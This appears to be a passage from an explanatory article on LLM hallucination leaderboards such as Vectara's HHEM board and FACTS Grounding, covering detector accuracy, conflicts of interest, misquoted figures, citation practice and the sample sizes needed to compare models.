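RT4CHART is the researchers' own detector, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against the source. HHEM rarely raised a false alarm in these tests but missed between two-fifths and three-quarters of the hallucinated answers. On the larger collection, HHEM's results imply a balanced accuracy of roughly 74%.

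These figures don't directly measure the judge on Vectara's current board. Yu and colleagues describe the detector as a commercial service, but the sources they cite for it include HHEM-2.1-Open, so it isn't clear which version they ran. They also built the winning detector and the larger set of labels. HHEM's recall more than doubles between the two collections, perhaps partly because only the larger one includes the data-to-text task.

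The missing labels also matter for FaithJudge, because its judge uses RAGTruth's human annotations as a guide for 439 of the 511 answers it checks for each model. If the annotators overlooked a type of error, the judge may miss it too. That would lower the measured hallucination rates, but it would affect the ranking only if some models made such errors more often than others.

Researchers still rely on RAGTruth. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG test set with human annotations precise enough to check a detector word by word. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (September 2026), a detector study, also uses the original collection.

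### Longer documents and unreliable labels

Most human-labelled collections use short texts, while FACTS and Vectara's new board include documents of up to 32,000 tokens. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues built TRIVIA+, a question-answering collection with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. All six detectors they tested did worse on the longest texts. The table shows F1 scores for three of the detectors, for hallucinated answers only.

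| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same judge with three worked examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Mistral 7B, trained as a detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

The average FACTS document has about 2,500 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 characters, which would put it in the last column. The trained detector lost the most accuracy, but Chen and colleagues didn't test HHEM, and HHEM's current commercial version can handle longer texts than the open one. F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are, so part of the drop could come from a different mix of answers in each group.

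People found the task hard as well. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sentence. Using human annotators to build a reference ranking for Vectara's new articles would probably take similar effort.

Labels produced by a language model are cheaper than human labels but can be very misleading. Chen and colleagues gave a judge three worked examples and tested it against both kinds of label. It appeared to be 93.0% accurate against the model-made labels, but was only 73.8% accurate against the human ones. The model-made labels were themselves only 74.9% accurate, and most of the judge's errors matched errors in those labels.

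Shared mistakes could likewise explain part of the agreement between the three judges in the first version of FACTS.

### Who runs the boards?

Vectara sells HHEM, the model that scores its leaderboard. The leaderboard advertises HHEM, and high hallucination rates for famous models make a hallucination detector seem more necessary. Vectara also keeps the current articles private and uses the commercial version of HHEM, so outsiders have to trust most of the process.

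There is no evidence that Vectara has adjusted the results to suit its business, and its researchers have been open about HHEM's weaknesses. They co-wrote the paper that reports 16 inversions for their own leaderboard and an average balanced accuracy of 65.8% for their own detector. However, the method that did better in that paper is also partly Vectara's.

Google has a more direct conflict of interest because it ranks its own models against competitors' models. Google models took the first three places in the original FACTS table and the first two grounding places in version 2. The two judges in version 2, one from Google and one from OpenAI, are also among the tested models.

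Google's choice of judges probably isn't the only reason for its early lead. In version 1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from rival companies, each gave a Google model the highest score. Jacovi and colleagues' merged ranking is further evidence, since it matched the final order. But Google chose the requests and the definition of an error used in all six rankings that were merged. If those happened to suit the way Google trains its models, merging the rankings wouldn't reveal it.

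Google's other safeguard is that Kaggle runs the tests and holds the private examples, so model developers can't submit scores they calculated themselves. However, Google owns Kaggle, and both FACTS papers list Kaggle among their authors' affiliations, so Kaggle isn't an independent auditor.

Private data protects both boards against models that were trained on the test, but it also prevents outsiders from finding garbled documents, unfair requests or wrong verdicts. Outsiders can check more of FACTS than of Vectara's current board because half of the FACTS examples are public, but Chen and colleagues point out that Google hasn't released the tested models' answers or the labels for those answers.

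### What can an outsider rerun?

| Board | What is public | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old articles | Articles, models' summaries and HHEM-2.1-Open | Rescore the published summaries and check the verdicts by hand |
| Vectara, new articles | Results and a description of the test | Try the commercial HHEM on other documents, but not reproduce the scores |
| FACTS Grounding | 860 examples and the version 1 judge prompts | Collect new answers to the public examples and have language models judge them |
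| FaithJudge | Code, source documents and human annotations | Run the whole test, with paid access to o3-mini |

A rerun of FACTS would be approximate. Cheng and colleagues don't print the revised judge prompt in their paper. With only 860 examples, a score of about 70% would have a margin of error of roughly three points. The companies that provide the judges may also update or withdraw them, which could affect FaithJudge too.

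Outsiders could still test whether the choice of judge affects the rankings by collecting several models' answers to the public FACTS examples and scoring them with both HHEM and the FACTS judges. If the two kinds of judge ranked the same answers differently, the documents and prompts couldn't be the cause. The commercial version of HHEM would suit these long documents better than the open one.

People would then need to check a random sample of the answers to find out which judge was right. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of one model's grounded answers, they would need about 140 grounded answers from that model to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. For ten models, that means at least 1,400 answers, nearly twice as many as in FaithBench.

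## How should a single leaderboard number be cited?

*AI Hallucination Rates Dropped 95%*, a blog post by the software vendor AI Magicx, says that "Gemini 2.0 Flash now hallucinates on just 0.7% of factual queries." The figure is the model's hallucination rate on Vectara's old articles. The post describes April 2024 as two years ago, so it seems to date from spring 2026, several months after Vectara replaced those articles.

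The 95% in the title also relies on a questionable baseline. AI Magicx compares 0.7% with rates of 15–20% for the best models two years earlier, but the leaders on Vectara's board had rates of about 3% when eDiscovery Today described it in 2024. A fall from 3% to 0.7% is about three-quarters, and even that comparison is unsound because Vectara changed its judge in between.

AI Magicx also uses the figure to recommend models for legal, medical and financial work. The old articles were mostly short news and encyclopedia passages, so results on them are weak evidence of how a model handles a contract.

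### Other outdated figures

ModelsLab's *LLM Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), another vendor's post, describes Vectara's board as a test on short documents, which was no longer true by then. The post gives GPT-5.2 a rate of "~8-12%" and Gemini 2.5 Pro "~10-15%". Vectara publishes one rate per model, to a tenth of a point, so these ranges can't have come directly from its table.

Old FACTS Grounding scores also remain in use. LLM Stats lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the current leader with 87.8%, without identifying it as a version 1 score. Lenz, an automated claim-checking site, quotes a Galileo page from February 2026, two months after version 2 came out, that still ranks Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental first with 83.6%.

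The Galileo page also concludes that between a fifth and a quarter of factual claims fail verification, but FACTS scores whole responses. A score of 83.6% means about one response in six failed. If each response made ten claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 1.8% per claim would produce that score.

### Rates presented as general

The Indian Express's *Perplexity most reliable AI chatbot for work tasks, ChatGPT ranks sixth* reports hallucination rates of 13% for Perplexity and about 30% for ChatGPT. It names the marketing agency behind the study but doesn't describe the questions, the documents or the method of checking answers, so readers can't tell whether the figures measure grounding.

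Academic writing can have the same fault. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on AI and misinformation, cites Vectara as part of its evidence that even the best AI tools produce false information at some baseline rate "regardless of how they are used". Vectara tests only summarization, so its results can't by themselves support a claim about every use, though the claim may be true.

A May 2025 New York Times report, excerpted in beSpacific's *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*, mentions hallucination rates as high as 79% "on one test", but the excerpt doesn't name the model or the test. eWeek's *AI's Errors Are Increasing Despite Advances in Reasoning* identifies them as OpenAI's o4-mini and SimpleQA, which supplies no document. The same model's rate was 48% on PersonQA, a test about public figures.

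Even the phrase "hallucination rate" can have an unexpected meaning. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explains that this measures how often the model answered when it didn't have the answer, not the share of all its answers that were false. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, gets 41 wrong and declines to answer four. Its hallucination rate is 41 ÷ 45, or 91%, although only 41% of its replies are wrong.

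A lower figure from the same test is easier to mistake for a grounding result. The headline of Voss (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, looks like it reports a Vectara score. Voss names the test and its version in the article, but sharing only the headline leaves both out.

### The FACTS suite score is not a grounding score

Grounding makes up only a quarter of the FACTS Score, and Cheng and colleagues recommend analyzing the suite's four tests separately for the fullest picture. Their December 2025 table shows how much the average can hide:

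| Model | FACTS Score for the whole suite | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% (1st) | 69.0% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% (2nd) | 74.2% (1st) |
| o3 | 52.0% (5th) | 36.2% (14th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% (8th) | 69.9% (2nd) |

Gemini 3 Pro's suite and grounding scores are almost equal, so a writer who cites its suite score as its grounding score will be close on the number but wrong about which model ranks first. For o3, the same mistake overstates grounding by 16 points. Across all 15 models, the suite and grounding rankings put 33 of the 105 pairs of models in opposite order, a Kendall's tau of 0.37.

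Google DeepMind sorted its launch table by the suite score, and news coverage also used that score. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* correctly labels the suite scores as the overall ranking, and VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* correctly reports that no model reached 70% across the suite. A reader could still wrongly conclude that no model reached 70% on grounding.

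Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), a lightly edited AI-written summary for journalists, restates the suite score as a claim that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. Its table of three models omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the highest grounding score. It also gives the range of grounding scores as 62% to 74%, but the lowest score in the full table is 29.3%.

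Company claims can also leave out the grounding result. AIgazine's *Google's Gemini 3 Pro Leads AI Rankings* repeats Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro cut errors by 55% on search and 35% on recall compared with its predecessor. The table supports both figures. On search, for instance, the error rate fell from 36.1% to 16.2%. But on grounding, the error rate rose by 20%, from 25.8% to 31.0%.

### What a citation needs

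A citation should let a reader find the same number again and see what it measures. The table lists the details needed for one result from each board.

| Detail | Vectara example | FACTS example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Board and version | Hallucination leaderboard, new articles | FACTS Grounding v2, not the whole suite |
| Date of the results | November 2025 | December 2025 |
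| Task | Summaries of over 7,700 articles | Answers to 1,719 requests about supplied documents |
| Judge | Vectara's commercial HHEM | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Refusals | Left out; answer rate of at least 95% | Ineligible responses count as inaccurate |
| Result and 95% margin | 3.3% flagged, ±0.4 points | 74.2% accurate, ±2.0 points |

The date matters even when the board's version stays the same. DEV.co notes that Vectara's rankings may shift as developers patch their models, and AI CERTs reports that researchers urge journalists to date every citation.

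The citation should also include the model's reasoning setting, if the board gives it. *Most Accurate AI in 2026* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 4.2% with extended thinking and about 8.3% without it. Those rates need checking against their original source, but they suggest that a citation without the setting could be wrong by a factor of two.

Writers are more likely to have to calculate the margin themselves than any other detail, because Vectara's announcement doesn't give one. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* mentions a study that criticized AI benchmarks more generally for comparing models without statistical validation.

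AI Magicx's sentence about Gemini 2.0 Flash could be rewritten like this:

> In August 2025, Vectara's HHEM-2.1 classifier flagged 0.7% (±0.5 percentage points) of the summaries that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for the company's original hallucination leaderboard. The test used about 1,000 mostly short articles and left out any that the model refused to summarize. Vectara has since replaced the test with a harder one.

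A citation should give the hallucination rate, followed by the model's answer rate from the same table. For a caption or a slide, "HHEM flagged 0.7% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries on Vectara's old test" is short and accurate. Neither the full citation nor this shorter one supports recommending the model for legal or medical work.

### Which comparisons are sound?

Two scores are comparable if they come from the same version of the same leaderboard, on the same date, and the gap between them is larger than the combined margin of error.

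| Statement | Sound? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding v2 | Yes | The gap is 4.6 points and the combined margin is 2.9 |
| GPT-5 did better than Gemini 3 Pro on FACTS Grounding v2 | No | The gap is only 0.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate, falling from 87.8% to 74.2% | No | Google changed the judges and their prompt between versions |
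| Flash-Lite fails 3.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.8% | No | The first figure is from Vectara and the second from FACTS |
| Flash-Lite will make errors in 3.3% of summaries of a firm's contracts | No | Vectara's articles are not that firm's contracts |

When a ranking merges several tests, readers can easily miss that the rates aren't directly comparable. *Most Accurate AI in 2026* ranks six models by hallucination rates from two sources, Vectara and DigitalApplied. A model could rank higher on that list simply because its rate came from the easier test.

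### Choosing a model for a particular use

The most useful board is the one whose task and documents are closest to the intended use. Vectara's board suits a company that wants summaries of reports, while FACTS Grounding better matches a tool that answers staff questions about a policy. For text written from database records, FaithJudge's data-to-text results are more relevant than either. If Vectara's board gives a rate for a field whose documents resemble the company's own, that rate may be more informative than the overall rate.

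The next step is to check whether the leading candidates keep their order on a second board. If they do, the choice depends less on one judge or one set of documents. If they don't, those models should go into the company's own test. Averaging the two boards' results wouldn't help, because they measure different things.

That test should use the company's own documents, prompts and model settings. In a RAG system, the models should receive the passages that the search step actually retrieves, including some that don't contain the answer. It's also worth checking for omissions, which a hallucination rate doesn't measure. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a hospital study that found that a tool built into patient records invented clinical details and also ignored most of the records.

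Using two different kinds of judge can reduce human checking. One could be a trained classifier and the other a language model from a company with no model on the shortlist. People then read every answer that at least one judge flags and a random sample of those that both pass. These readers shouldn't know which model wrote which answer.

Suppose one model writes 600 answers, with these results:

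| Judges' verdicts | Answers | Answers people read | Ungrounded answers found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| They disagree | 60 | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| Both pass | 520 | 104 | 2 | 10 |
| All answers | 600 | 184 | 40 | 48 |

The estimated rate is 48 ÷ 600, or 8%, and people read fewer than a third of the answers. But two errors in a sample of 104 is weak evidence. The 520 could plausibly contain anywhere from about three to 35 errors, so the model's overall rate could be as low as 7% or as high as 12%. If the choice between two models is close, people need to read many more of the answers that both judges passed.

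### How many answers are enough to tell 4% from 8%?

A model with an 8% rate gives twice as many ungrounded answers as one with a 4% rate, but a small test can easily miss the difference. On 100 documents, the expected counts are eight and four, and there is about a one-in-seven chance that the worse model ties or beats the better one.

A standard formula gives the number of answers, n, needed from each model:

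n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when the models are equally good. For rates of 4% and 8%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 550

The test therefore needs about 550 answers from each model. It needs about 740 for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 4% from 6% takes about 1,900, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

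Giving both models the same documents can reduce these figures, because the comparison then depends only on the documents where one model fails and the other doesn't. If half of the better model's errors fall on documents where the other model also fails, about 385 documents are enough.

These numbers hold only if people check every answer without mistakes. An automated judge's errors shrink the observed gap between the models, so detecting the gap takes a much larger sample. The table applies the formula to the error rates researchers have measured for two judges.

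| Who checks the answers | Answers needed from each model to tell 4% from 8% |
|---|---|
| People who make no mistakes | about 550 |
| Commercial HHEM-2.3, with its error rates on short meeting transcripts | about 1,900 |
| GPT-5, with its error rates on Google's test of the FACTS v2 judges | more than 12,000 |

These judges could be more or less accurate on another company's documents. They may also be biased towards one of the two models, so the human check is needed even when automated verdicts are easy to get.

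### Is one number enough for a first screening?

A company that has 40 models to choose from can't test them all. One leaderboard number is often enough to make a shortlist, provided that the leaderboard resembles the intended use and the cut-off is generous. A model that trails by 30 points on FACTS Grounding v2 is a poor first choice for answering questions about documents, because the gap is larger than any plausible margin of error.

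The choice of number still matters at this stage. The top five models by FACTS Score include Grok 4 and o3, which rank 10th and 14th for grounding, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.5, which rank 2nd and 5th. A shortlist of the top 25 models on Vectara's leaderboard at launch would have excluded Gemini 3 Pro, which ranks fourth on FACTS Grounding.

Leaving a good model off the shortlist is also a worse mistake than including a weak one, because the weak model only adds some testing, while the good one never gets tested. Taking the top few models from each of two relevant boards takes little more work than using one board, and it keeps a model in contention when only one of them ranks it badly.
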